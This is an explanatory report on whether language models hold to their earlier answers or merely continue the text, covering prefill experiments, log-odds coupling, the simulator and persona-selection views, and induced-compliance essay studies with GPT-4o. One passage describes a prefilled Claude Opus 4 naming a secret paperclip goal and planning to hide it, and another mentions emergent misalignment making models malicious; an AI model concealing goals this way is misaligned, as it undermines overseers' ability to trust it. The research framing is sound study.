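# Do language models commit to their earlier answers, or only continue the text?

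## How an earlier answer reaches a later one

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their answers often depend on what they answered earlier in the same conversation. Suppose a user asks whether chess is a sport, and the model answers Yes. The user then asks whether chess is physically demanding, and the model answers Yes again, although it usually answers No when that question comes on its own. Why does the first answer affect the second?

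A model that answers Yes twice may have taken a position and be sticking to it, roughly as a person might after speaking up in a meeting. Or it may only be producing text that fits the conversation, since after one Yes another Yes fits better. According to the simulator reading, the best-known version of this second view, a model predicts what some character would say next, and any beliefs belong to the character.

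### One text, processed from the top

The model receives a conversation as a single text, though a chat window shows it as separate turns. Software joins the operator's instructions (the system prompt), every user message and every earlier reply in order, with short markers to show where each turn begins and ends. Text marked as the model's own is called an assistant turn. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next word.

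The software splits the context into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. At each layer, components called attention heads let each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The revised lists are the model's internal states. The network uses the state at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it picks the marker that ends the turn.

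So when the user asks whether chess is physically demanding, the context already contains the question about whether chess is a sport and the answer "Yes". The model's internal states at the new question can draw on its state at that "Yes", and this is the only way the earlier answer can affect the later one. The network's parameters stay fixed during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to Claude is stateless by default, and the developer sends the full history with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same rule for OpenAI's models.

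Storing a conversation between messages gives the network no new information. To save money, providers often store the internal states for an unchanged opening stretch of text, but the network would compute the same states again from the same words. Anthropic is also trying out a service that keeps the conversation on its own servers for a few minutes, which changes only where the transcript is stored. Reasoning matters more, because an earlier answer can come with text that the user never reads but the network still processes. Many current models write out some reasoning before the visible answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on Claude, the developer receives this reasoning as an encrypted block and returns it with each later message.

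Suppose a model answers Yes without any accompanying reasoning, and in another copy of the conversation an experimenter types Yes at the same spot. The two texts are identical, so the network computes the same states from both, apart from rounding, and gives the same probabilities for whatever comes next. The model has no separate record of having produced the word. If it treats an answer as its own, it must do so based on the text, such as the marker on the turn, any reasoning alongside the answer, or perhaps how well the words match what it would have been likely to write. Commitment to an earlier answer, if there is any, must therefore lie in how the network processes the transcript.

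How an earlier answer affects a later one depends on training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, or with more questions if the text looks like a quiz. Further training, on examples of good replies and on scores for the model's own output, produces a post-trained model that reliably answers as an assistant. All commercial chat products use post-trained models. A base model hasn't been specially trained to be one particular speaker, so any consistency it shows comes from predicting human writing, in which people mostly agree with what they just said. If the post-trained version of the same network holds to its answers more firmly, the difference came from the later training.

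### Why agreement proves little

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) pairs of yes/no questions. For example, a model might be asked whether most politicians are honest and whether most are trustworthy, and answer No to both.

A language model that answers No when asked whether politicians are honest may also answer No when asked whether they are trustworthy, for any of three reasons. It may be disposed to answer No to each question. This standing disposition is how it tends to answer a question asked alone, with no earlier answer in the context. Or the first No may have made the second more likely because of its content. "Honest" and "trustworthy" mean nearly the same thing, and a text that has just described politicians as dishonest rarely goes on to call them trustworthy. This is conditioning, the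 dependence of the next output on the text in the context. It doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so a remark from the user or a newspaper quotation could have a similar effect. Finally, the model may hold to its No because it gave that answer itself. In this report, "commitment" means only this last case, in which the model sticks to an earlier answer beyond what the answer's content and the standing disposition explain.

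All of these produce matching answers, and the standing disposition alone can produce many. If a model answers No to each of two questions 90% of the time, and neither answer affects the other, the two will still match in 82% of conversations (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). A system prompt that tells the model to answer as a cynic would raise that figure, again without either answer affecting the other.

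Rerunning the conversation many times with the same context lets a researcher compare the runs where the model happens to answer Yes to the honesty question with those where it answers No. But one of the two answers may rarely appear. In Armstrong's tests of 19 post-trained models, the model put at least 99% probability on its own answer to the later question, asked alone, in 23,050 of 34,200 pairs. Every question was also asked first in some pairs, so the unlikely first answer would often appear less than once in a hundred runs. Reruns also cannot separate conditioning from commitment, because every earlier answer in them is both text in the context and the model's own.

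### Writing the answer for the model

Experimenters can write the earlier answer themselves and place it in the assistant turn, so that the model appears to have said something it did not generate. Researchers call this inserted answer a prefill.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used trivial preferences for the purpose. With harmful or political material a model might back away from an inserted answer because of what it contains, whoever seemed to have written it. They kept a question for a given model only if the model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings. Asked to choose between indie games and blockbuster games, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 picks indie games. The researchers then wrote a reply in its name that came down for blockbusters, and added a user message asking for one final answer. Here the standing disposition points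 one way and the inserted text the other, so whichever way the model goes, the result is informative. (In the example they print, it went back to indie games.)

The model's task depends on where the text is inserted. Wang and colleagues inserted whole past replies, the first 15 to 30 words of a reply (cut off mid-sentence), and the beginning of a stretch of reasoning. The model starts a new turn after a whole past reply, but after a cut-off opening it has to finish a sentence it didn't write, so grammar as well as opinion influences how it continues.

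A weakness of inserting answers into a model's turn is that the model may react to the oddness of an answer it would almost never give. Armstrong inserts a single word, Yes or No, which at least removes differences of style. He still lists as a limitation that generated answers may affect a model differently from inserted ones.

Commercial providers have also begun to restrict some of these methods. As of late 2026, developers can still write past assistant messages by hand on Claude, as Anthropic's own example does with Claude Opus 5.5. But only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a transcript that ends partway through the assistant's turn; later models return an error. Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, developers also cannot turn off Claude Fable 5.1's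 reasoning, so an experimenter cannot count on an immediate one-word answer.

Editing a real conversation has become harder too. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reject a request if anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model produced that block. Anthropic applies the same check to Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. The check is meant to stop outsiders from extracting the reasoning to train rival models, but it also hinders experiments on earlier answers. An experimenter can still swap an earlier answer by asking Anthropic to drop the mismatched block and all the reasoning after it. The check doesn't affect a transcript written by hand from the start, with no reasoning in it, because there is nothing to compare.

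Other providers differ in what they allow. OpenAI's guide shows developers how to construct a past conversation by hand, using GPT-5.5 as its example. Alibaba's Qwen models have a regular feature, Partial Mode, that lets developers write the start of an answer for the model to continue. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider, with models from 14 laboratories, and 23 continued an unfinished sentence every time instead of starting over. The models they went on to study included two of Google's Gemini Flash models, DeepSeek V3 and three Claude models. Researchers who run open-weight models themselves control every token, so they don't need a provider to support these methods.

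### Log-odds and coupling

To measure how far an earlier answer moves a later one, Armstrong uses the log-odds of Yes: the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Zero means an even chance, positive values favour Yes and negative values favour No. The coupling between two questions is then a difference of two log-odds:

coupling = log-odds of Yes on the later question after an inserted Yes, minus the same after an inserted No.

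Here are some invented figures for the question whether chess is physically demanding.

| What comes before the question | Probability of Yes | Log-odds of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | −1.99 |
| "Is chess a sport?" answered Yes | 30% | −0.85 |
| "Is chess a sport?" answered No | 10% | −2.20 |

The coupling is −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35. It is positive, so the later answer shifts toward the earlier one, though No remains the likelier reply in every case. The coupling does not show how much each inserted answer contributes. Comparison with the question asked alone shows that the inserted Yes produces a shift of about 1.15 and the inserted No a shift of only about 0.2.

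Logarithms are useful because models are so often nearly certain. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small as a probability, but it takes the odds from 99:1 to 999:1 and raises the log-odds by 2.3, more than in the chess example.

Coupling removes the effect of a model's standing disposition, because the same later question appears on both sides of the subtraction. It does not separate conditioning from commitment. Armstrong calls the whole effect "self-commitment", a broader use of the word than this report's, since his design never attributes the same Yes to another speaker. Positive coupling is also not the same as consistency. Someone who has just called chess a sport might sensibly deny that it is mainly a hobby, and a model that did the same would show negative coupling on that pair. Across Armstrong's 22 models, the share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100%, so the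 pull toward a matching Yes in the opening example is far from universal.

### Where the readings part

The two readings make different predictions once an experimenter interferes with the earlier answer.

| What the experimenter does | If the model only continues the text | If the model is committed to its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the earlier answer and its reasoning | Returns to its standing disposition | The same |
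| Asks for a choice and keeps it unwritten | Reruns from the same point reveal different choices | Reruns reveal the same choice, if the model chose in advance |
| Inserts an answer the model would not give | Follows it as far as the words make likely | Follows it only if it takes the answer for its own |
| Credits the same answer to a user or another model | Much the same pull | A clearly weaker pull |

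Deleting an earlier answer from the conversation can't show whether the model was committed to it, because a stateless model keeps no other record of it. If a user instead asks the model to think of a number and keep it secret, no number has been sampled yet, so any choice would have to be in the internal states computed from the conversation so far. Those states are the same on every rerun, so if they determine a number, the model should reveal the same one each time. This tests whether the model chose in advance, which is not quite commitment, since a model might choose nothing in advance and still hold firmly to whatever number it samples.

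Inserting an answer the model didn't give may not show whether it commits to its answers or only continues the text. If a model that commits to its answers wrongly treats the inserted one as its own, it will defend it and look the same as a model that continues whatever text it gets. A return to the usual answer is also ambiguous, because a strong tendency toward that answer can outweigh one contrary line, whoever wrote it.

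Changing which speaker is credited with the earlier answer comes closest to testing commitment, but the speaker label is also part of the text. In human writing, a person who has said Yes usually keeps to it, while the next speaker may well disagree, so a good text predictor would give more weight to an earlier line from the same speaker. Commitment therefore requires that other people's answers have less influence, but the simulator reading is compatible with that too. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps somewhat. If the gap between the influence of own and borrowed answers is just as wide in the base model, human writing is enough to explain it. If the gap grows with post-training, something about becoming an assistant added to it, though a defender of the simulator reading could reply that post-training only taught the model to predict a more consistent character.

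## The case that the model only continues the text

Armstrong's tests include no instruction for a model to agree with itself. The earlier answer is simply present in the context, yet in many pairs the later answer moves toward it. If the model only continues the text, something other than commitment to its earlier answer must cause this shift. Proponents of the simulator reading look for the cause in how developers train the network.

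### Predicting a speaker

To train a base model, developers adjust its parameters at each position in existing text, so as to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that the network never meets the consequences of its own output at this stage, so it has no incentive to model them. (They go on to argue that later training changes this.)

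Much of that text consists of people talking, arguing or answering questions, and it is easier to predict what a person will say next if you know what sort of person is speaking. For example, a forum poster who has just praised homeopathy is more likely than most to distrust vaccines. A network that uses the first remark will better predict what the poster says about vaccines, even without a label describing the poster.

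Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this view to chat assistants. They start with a base model and put a short script before the conversation, describing a helpful assistant and giving some sample dialogue. The model continues the script with the sort of thing such an assistant would say. They call the model, together with the procedure that draws words from it, a simulator, a term already in use on AI forums in 2022. They call the characters it produces simulacra. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense". On their account, it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the character.

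One of their examples concerns a model whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When asked who the reigning champions are, it names France. A person who gave that answer would hold a false belief. They argue that the model is playing a person who was well informed as of 2018, and that the false belief belongs to that person.

The model's character is also not settled when the conversation begins. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor who finds out who the character is as the scene goes on. Many characters fit the script at first, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues make the same claim about a model that has agreed to think of an object for a guessing game, and experimenters can check that claim. If the model answers Yes when asked whether chess is a sport, the remaining characters are those who take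 chess seriously as a contest, and they are also more likely to call it physically demanding.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of studies that credit AI systems with scheming, makes this case more bluntly. It argues that people who pretend to be someone else keep their own beliefs, whereas AI models have no unique character and are "role play machines". If that is right, the model has no opinion of its own about chess that its second answer could be faithful to.

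### Two kinds of speaker

An arithmetic example shows how far this explanation can go. Suppose a thousand speakers each answer two yes/no questions. Half are agreeable and say Yes to either question with probability 0.9. The other half are sceptical and say Yes with probability 0.2. Each speaker answers the second question independently of the first. A reader of the transcripts can see the answers but not which kind of speaker gave them.

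Before any answer, the best prediction for a Yes on the second question is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

On average, 450 agreeable and 100 sceptical speakers answer Yes to the first question, so 82% of those who say Yes are agreeable. Of these 550 speakers, 425 (405 agreeable and 20 sceptical) will say Yes again, or 77%. The other 450 speakers, 50 agreeable and 400 sceptical, answer No to the first question. Of these, 125 (45 agreeable and 80 sceptical) will say Yes to the second question, or 28%.

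| What the reader has seen | Chance that the speaker is agreeable | Chance of Yes on the second question | Log-odds of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| A first answer of Yes | 82% | 77% | 1.22 |
| A first answer of No | 11% | 28% | −0.96 |

The coupling is 1.22 − (−0.96), or about 2.2. That is a strong pull toward the earlier answer, even though no speaker in the example is committed to one. Each speaker would have given the second answer with the same probability whatever they had said first. The reader's prediction changes because the first answer is evidence about who is speaking, and an ideal text predictor would update in the same way.

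The same explanation can also account for a pull away from the earlier answer, which a simple habit of repeating Yes could not produce. If the agreeable speakers in the example instead say Yes to the second question with probability 0.2, and the sceptical ones with probability 0.9, the coupling is about −2.25. The explanation therefore fits the wide spread in coupling that Armstrong found between models.

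The first answer's pull on the second also depends on the reader not knowing what kind of speaker is talking. Suppose that 99% of speakers are agreeable, so the reader is nearly sure of the kind from the start. The chance of a second Yes is then 90% after a first Yes and 85% after a first No, and the coupling falls to about 0.5. If the reader knows the kind for certain, the coupling is zero. On this explanation, coupling should therefore be weaker where the context has already made clear who is talking.

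### Earlier answers as evidence

The reader in the example is applying Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities from evidence. With log-odds, applying the rule only requires addition. The log-odds that the speaker is agreeable start at 0, a first Yes adds 1.5 (the natural logarithm of 0.9 divided by 0.2), and a first No subtracts 2.1. Each further Yes or No would change the log-odds by the same amounts.

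Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether language models behave roughly like this. They asked models whether a statement was something they would say, using five sets of a thousand questions. Each set described a persona that post-trained models normally avoid, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They placed up to 128 earlier exchanges before the question, and in each one the assistant gave the answer that fitted the persona. Half of these answers were Yes and half were No, so copying the most common answer would not have helped a model match the persona.

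With few earlier answers, the model mostly kept to its usual replies. As the researchers added more, the probability of a fitting answer climbed slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off near certainty. They described the curve with a formula:

log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of earlier answers, and γ sets how much the first of them counts. The last term covers activation steering, a second way of influencing a model, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to its internal states. They add it with strength m, and a is the effect per unit of strength. If α were 0, every earlier answer would count equally, as in the two-speaker example, but the models' evidence built up more slowly. With an α of 0.5, a hundred earlier answers would count only ten times as much as one. Under the formula, the first answer in a conversation also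 counts for more than any later one, which matters for experiments that insert a single Yes.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with results that Bigelow and colleagues had kept out of the fitting. That is impressive, but the test was narrow. The held-out results used other steering strengths with the same personas, and the formula has four adjustable parameters for each persona. The researchers fitted it to averages over many questions and considered only two options at a time, the persona or its absence. The other models they tested were of similar size. A good fit also doesn't show that anything inside the network carries out the calculation.

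"Belief" in their title refers to the probability that the network, in effect, assigns to the persona. A network can assign high probability to the idea that it is voicing a narcissist without agreeing with the narcissist's opinions.

The main weakness of this evidence on the question of commitment is that all the earlier answers were in the assistant's own turns. The same curves could therefore show a model sticking more and more firmly to its record. But a defender of that reading would still have to explain why the record carries over, with the right mixture of Yes and No, to statements the model hasn't answered yet. The most natural explanation is that the model has inferred what sort of speaker gives such answers. This doesn't exclude commitment, but any commitment would belong to that speaker.

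### A character that keeps its word

Many people who hold the simulator reading accept this. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) doubt that it makes sense to attribute goals to a network, but think it does for the characters in its stories. In a story that a Claude base model completed for them, a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes a lukewarm one. It is reasonable to say that he wants the job, although the network doesn't.

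Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extend this idea to chat assistants. In their view, the network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On one version, which they call the operating system view, the network has no purposes of its own and runs the Assistant much as the laws of physics run a human being. The Assistant might then be committed to its earlier answers even though the network is not.

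In one example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it, stopping just before the name of a secret goal that it should be careful not to reveal. The model filled in making paperclips, the stock goal of a rogue AI in stories and thought experiments, and then planned how to answer without revealing it. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude any such goal. They think the network chose a likely secret for an AI character to have. This is only one transcript, and the unfinished sentence required some kind of goal. But the model's planning was consistent with the goal it had filled in, even though that goal existed only because an experimenter had written half a sentence.

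Is a committed character a real case of commitment, or a new name for predictable text? Suppose a thousand identical people each say Yes to the first question with probability 0.55. They then feel bound by their answers, so those who said Yes say it again 77% of the time, while those who said No say Yes only 28% of the time. These people are committed to their answers, but their transcripts are statistically identical to those of the agreeable and sceptical speakers, and a network trained on either set would show the same coupling of 2.2.

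The two populations give different results once the context identifies the speaker. Among the agreeable and sceptical speakers, the first answer then adds no information, and the coupling disappears. Among the people who feel bound by their answers, the coupling stays at 2.2, because their first answer affects what they do next. So the idea of a committed character is more than a change of label. It implies that some of the pull should remain when the context has already settled who is speaking and the content of the two questions can't account for it. Such a character would meet the working definition of commitment, since it sticks to an answer because the answer was its own.

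On the simulator reading, this commitment still does not belong to the network, just as a turncoat's disloyalty does not belong to the actor who plays him. If a system prompt makes the speaker fickle, the commitment should vanish, with nothing underneath to resist the change. This matters a lot to anyone asking what the network would do in every role it can play, but less to a user, who deals only with the character. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that the difference between really acting for oneself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot" once the system can affect the world, for instance by sending email.

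*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether models that play a character come to represent the character's beliefs as true. The models played characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who thought that the Sun went round the Earth. The study used truth probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal states whether it represents a statement as true. Instructions in the prompt, examples in the context and ordinary fine-tuning on examples all changed what the models asserted, with little change in what the probes detected. Of these three methods, an earlier answer in a conversation most resembles the examples in the context. It therefore seems likely that a model can defend a position it took two messages ago while its internal representation of the facts stays the same.

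That supports the separation of character and network, with two qualifications. The result concerns matters of fact, and it is less clear what a truth probe would measure on a question like whether chess is a sport. Some kinds of training also moved the internal representation. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in general. Open Character Training, a method for training a chosen character into a model, produced a smaller shift that was clearest in the larger model. If training can move a character's views into the network, the separation may be weakest for the assistant, the character that developers train most heavily.

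### Does post-training leave only a predictor?

The argument starts from the premise that training rewards predicting text. But post-training rewards replies that people prefer or that solve a task, and it works almost entirely on the assistant's turns. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about base models in 2023, called the effect of fine-tuning on their metaphor "unclear" and acknowledged that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down.

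A coin-toss experiment gives some evidence that the preferences post-training gives the assistant also affect text in someone else's voice. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on the toss. Heads meant a probability puzzle, one of the tasks it most prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's turn. It continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 variations it kept favouring the outcome that led to the preferred task, whereas the base model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained from typically gave each side about 50%. A pure predictor would not favour one side of a coin because the assistant preferred the task attached to it.

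Marks and colleagues conclude that the strictest view, that a post-trained model is still just a predictor, is too strong. They offer three possible explanations for the coin toss result. The network itself may have taken on the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would wish, or the assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. Only the first is clearly incompatible with the simulator reading, and the result doesn't show which is correct. The text also contained no earlier answer for the model to stick to, so the experiment is evidence about whether the network has preferences, and only indirectly about commitment.

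G. and Lindsey (who also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*) studied how models respond to earlier text more directly. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly sure of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Each model had the lowest entropy when reading its own answers. Across model families, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap, and neither did post-trained models with only about two billion parameters.

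Inserted openings had a matching effect. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and began the reply for it with the words "Haggis is". The model was less certain throughout the rest of the reply than when the user had asked about haggis directly. The base model became more certain, presumably because the inserted words narrowed an open question, as one would expect of a predictor. After post-training, the model seems to become less certain when the opening differs from what it would have said.

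A defender of the simulator reading has a fairly good reply, much of which G. and Lindsey suggest themselves. Even a base model grows more certain after a run of unsurprising words. Post-training makes the assistant's style very predictable to the network, so the model's own replies are full of unsurprising words, which make it more certain still. The network doesn't need to recognise itself for this to happen. Evidence from the stages of training also supports this reading. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, the gap appeared after training on example replies and spread after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Both stages use fixed collections of text, so the effect can develop without the model experiencing the results of its own actions.

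The reply doesn't cover every result. G. and Lindsey also added single words to a text and varied how surprising each word was. In a chat format, the post-trained model became more certain even when a word was exactly as surprising as it should have expected. The effect was much weaker in the base model, and in the post-trained model on ordinary web text. Post-training had therefore tied some extra certainty to the assistant's role, beyond the general mechanism. G. and Lindsey don't claim to know how, and they tested simple prompts on models well behind the current frontier.

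A model may predict the next word with high confidence when reading its own prose without giving extra weight to the position it took there, so its confidence does not show commitment. The entropy results are evidence against the idea that a model is still only a text predictor after post-training, but they are consistent with the milder view that the network portrays one heavily trained character.

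A weakness of the milder view is that it can explain almost any result. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does, answered No, and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and failed because it had contradictory ideas of how the Assistant answers such questions. They may be right, but if consistent answers show a consistent character and inconsistent ones show a failed portrayal, no pattern of answers could count against the view.

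The two-speaker example gives a testable prediction. Post-training greatly reduces the network's uncertainty about who is speaking, so the part of the coupling that comes from guessing the speaker should shrink. If coupling stays strong or grows where the assistant's character is already settled and the content of the questions can't explain it, the simulator reading can be right only if the character is itself committed to its earlier answers. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training could make models less like their base versions, but they saw no sign during 2025 that their account had become less accurate about how assistants behave.

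## The case that the model is committed to its answers

Language models have no known feelings, so a model's character can be committed to its answers only if commitment doesn't depend on feelings. Contracts are an example of this kind of commitment, since they can bind a company, which has no feelings. A contract binds the company because the company signed it, and it still holds when a better offer arrives, though a court may set it aside if someone forced the company to sign. No court holds a language model to its answers, so anything that does must come from the network, but the same features can serve as working criteria for commitment in a model.

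For a model, giving an answer corresponds to signing. If the model is committed to its answer, the same words should influence its later replies less when a user or another model supplied them. Arguments and instructions should also sway it less than they would sway a model that had not yet answered. And an answer the model gave freely should influence it more than one a user ordered it to give, because anyone who speaks on orders can attribute the words to the orders.

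None of this requires the model to feel anything. The criterion of free choice is also convenient for experimenters, who can keep the model as the author and change only how much freedom the request seems to allow.

### Essays about Putin

Psychologists test this with a standard procedure called induced compliance, in which they get people to argue for something they don't believe and then ask for their opinion. Someone who opposes single-payer healthcare but agrees to write in support of it as a favour will often come to like the policy more. If an employer orders the same essay, the writer's view usually changes little or not at all.

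This is a harder test of commitment than the chess questions. A model that calls chess a sport has stated a view that its later answers can contradict. Writing an essay to help someone doesn't commit the writer to its position, so the writer can believe the opposite without contradiction.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the procedure on OpenAI's GPT-4o in October 2024, through the ordinary ChatGPT website with memory turned off. They told the model that they were collecting essays portraying Vladimir Putin as a good or a bad leader. They said it could freely choose which kind to write, but that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. In control conversations, they asked for an essay on the normal distribution, or bell curve.

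They then announced an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay. It rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policy and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another. GPT-4o's verbal and numerical ratings sometimes differed, so the researchers averaged the two. For example, it might call Putin "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5.

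The first study had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay. On a standardised scale, where 0 is the average of all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation, Putin scored 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after a hostile one. (The researchers preregistered both of their studies, though they had collected the data for the first one, without looking at them, before they registered it.)

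Psychologists usually express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by a d of 3.8, far more than in studies of people, partly because 50 people differ from one another much more than 50 runs of one model do. In one pilot, GPT-4o gave the same rating in all 50 conversations of one group, and d rose above 10. Differences in scale points are easier to interpret. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the model rated Putin's leadership about 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after a hostile one, and his effect on Russia about 2 points higher.

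The second study tested the effect of free choice in 900 conversations, divided equally among six conditions. Half of the conversations used the wording above. In the other half, the researchers gave an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." In the rare cases where the model wouldn't write the essay they wanted, they discarded the conversation and ran it again, so the choice was an illusion, as it usually is in experiments on people.

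| Essay | Average rating, ordered | Average rating, free choice | Shift from control, ordered | Shift from control, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | 0.946 | 1.236 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 | | |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.813 | −1.086 |

Free choice increased the shift by about 0.3 in both directions, and both increases were statistically significant. The gap between Putin's ratings after favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when the essays were ordered and 2.32 when they were freely chosen, or about a third wider. A direct comparison of the ratings after freely chosen and ordered essays gives an effect size (d) of 0.98 for the favourable essays but only 0.25 for the hostile ones, and the difference for the hostile essays narrowly missed significance with the numerical ratings alone. Lehr and colleagues explain that free choice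 raised Putin's ratings slightly overall, which hid part of the effect of the hostile essays.

The effect of choice was less consistent in the pilots. In the first two it appeared only for hostile essays. The third and fourth were inconclusive, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had changed the model between pilots. They then added a step in which GPT-4o had to agree, in ten words or fewer, that it had (or hadn't) freely chosen to write the essay. With that step, a pilot on the Chinese leader Xi Jinping showed the effect for both favourable and hostile essays, with only 20 conversations per condition. Another on Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, showed it only for favourable essays. The main study found the effect without this step and in a much larger sample, which is the best reason to take it seriously.

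### What the offer of a choice adds to the text

Lehr and colleagues expected the essay to have some influence whatever the wording, because favourable text makes further favourable text more likely, which they call a context window effect. They argue that this effect should not depend on choice, so the extra shift must have another source. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self that serves as a point of reference for its behaviour. They say that this is probably a kind of mimicry, and that it doesn't imply consciousness or free will.

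The argument's weak step is the assumption that a context effect would be the same whether or not the model was offered a choice. The offer is itself text, and it changes what a reader can infer about the writer from the essay. Suppose half of a thousand writers admire a politician and half don't. Someone asks them all for a favourable essay but tells them they can refuse, and 450 of the admirers and 200 of the critics write one. A reader who sees a favourable essay should then put the chance that its writer is an admirer at 69% (450 of 650). If the writers have no choice and all comply, the chance stays at 50%.

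A good predictor of text would therefore predict that a writer who chose freely will rate the politician higher afterwards than one who was ordered to write. It needs only some knowledge of how people's words relate to their opinions, not a self. The same inference about the speaker explains why one Yes makes another Yes more likely.

The guess doesn't explain everything in the table. If everyone obeys an order, an essay written under orders is no evidence of its writer's views, but GPT-4o's ratings still moved about three quarters as far under orders as they did with a choice. Lehr and colleagues point out that this is unusual in people. Something else must have caused most of the shift. The model may draw on the one-sided arguments it has just written when it rates Putin. The request could also matter, since someone who insists on a favourable essay may appear to want a favourable rating.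 The researchers called the ratings an unrelated task to weaken that impression.

The two requests also differ in ways that have little to do with freedom. The free version mentions both kinds of essay and says which one the researchers lack, while the ordered version contains "must" and "insist". Any of these words might affect the essay or the later rating. To check whether the essays differed, the researchers had another company's model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, for how favourable they were and for how well they would satisfy a reader who already agreed. The differences were small, and allowing for them reduced the extra effect of choice only from 0.563 to 0.528. The hostile essays that GPT-4o wrote by choice were slightly milder than the ordered ones, although the ratings that followed them were lower.

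Stronger essays are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But four scores can't capture every difference between two 600-word essays, and most of the essays scored close to the top mark for clarity. A more convincing test would place the same essay after each of the two requests by inserting it in the assistant turn.

GPT-4o may also have recognised the procedure. Lehr and colleagues modelled their free-choice wording on standard dissonance experiments, which almost certainly appeared in GPT-4o's training text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports classic psychology experiments on language models, with the experiment named in the system prompt in one condition and no psychological vocabulary in the other. Some effects appeared only when the experiment was named. The model may have recognised it and behaved as a subject is supposed to, though the name might also have given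 away the expected answer. Lehr and colleagues never named their procedure, so if such effects depend on the name, recognition is a less likely explanation of their results.

### The same essay from another author

Neither study credited the same essay to someone else, so neither could show that the essay affected the ratings because GPT-4o had written it. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) partly addressed this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* by repeating the first study three times with the original prompts. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, as before, and in others the user's message included it. They ran the study on the ChatGPT website, then through OpenAI's programming interface, and finally in a single block of text with tags marking who had written what. The ratings moved toward the essay all three times, whether it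 came from the model or the user.

Cummins and colleagues also object to treating the context window as a rival hypothesis, because an earlier answer can affect later ones only through the context. They are right, and the question is then which features of the context matter. Lehr and colleagues had used "context window" more narrowly, for the spread of a favourable or hostile tone from one passage to the next.

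The experiments in the letter show that the model's ratings move even when it didn't write the essay. This is compatible with commitment, which implies only that the model's own essay should move the ratings further than the same essay from a user. Comparing the two may also understate commitment, because a user who supplies an essay in praise of Putin may seem to admire him. A model that tends to agree with users would then shift its ratings whoever wrote the essay, and this could hide any extra weight it gives its own words.

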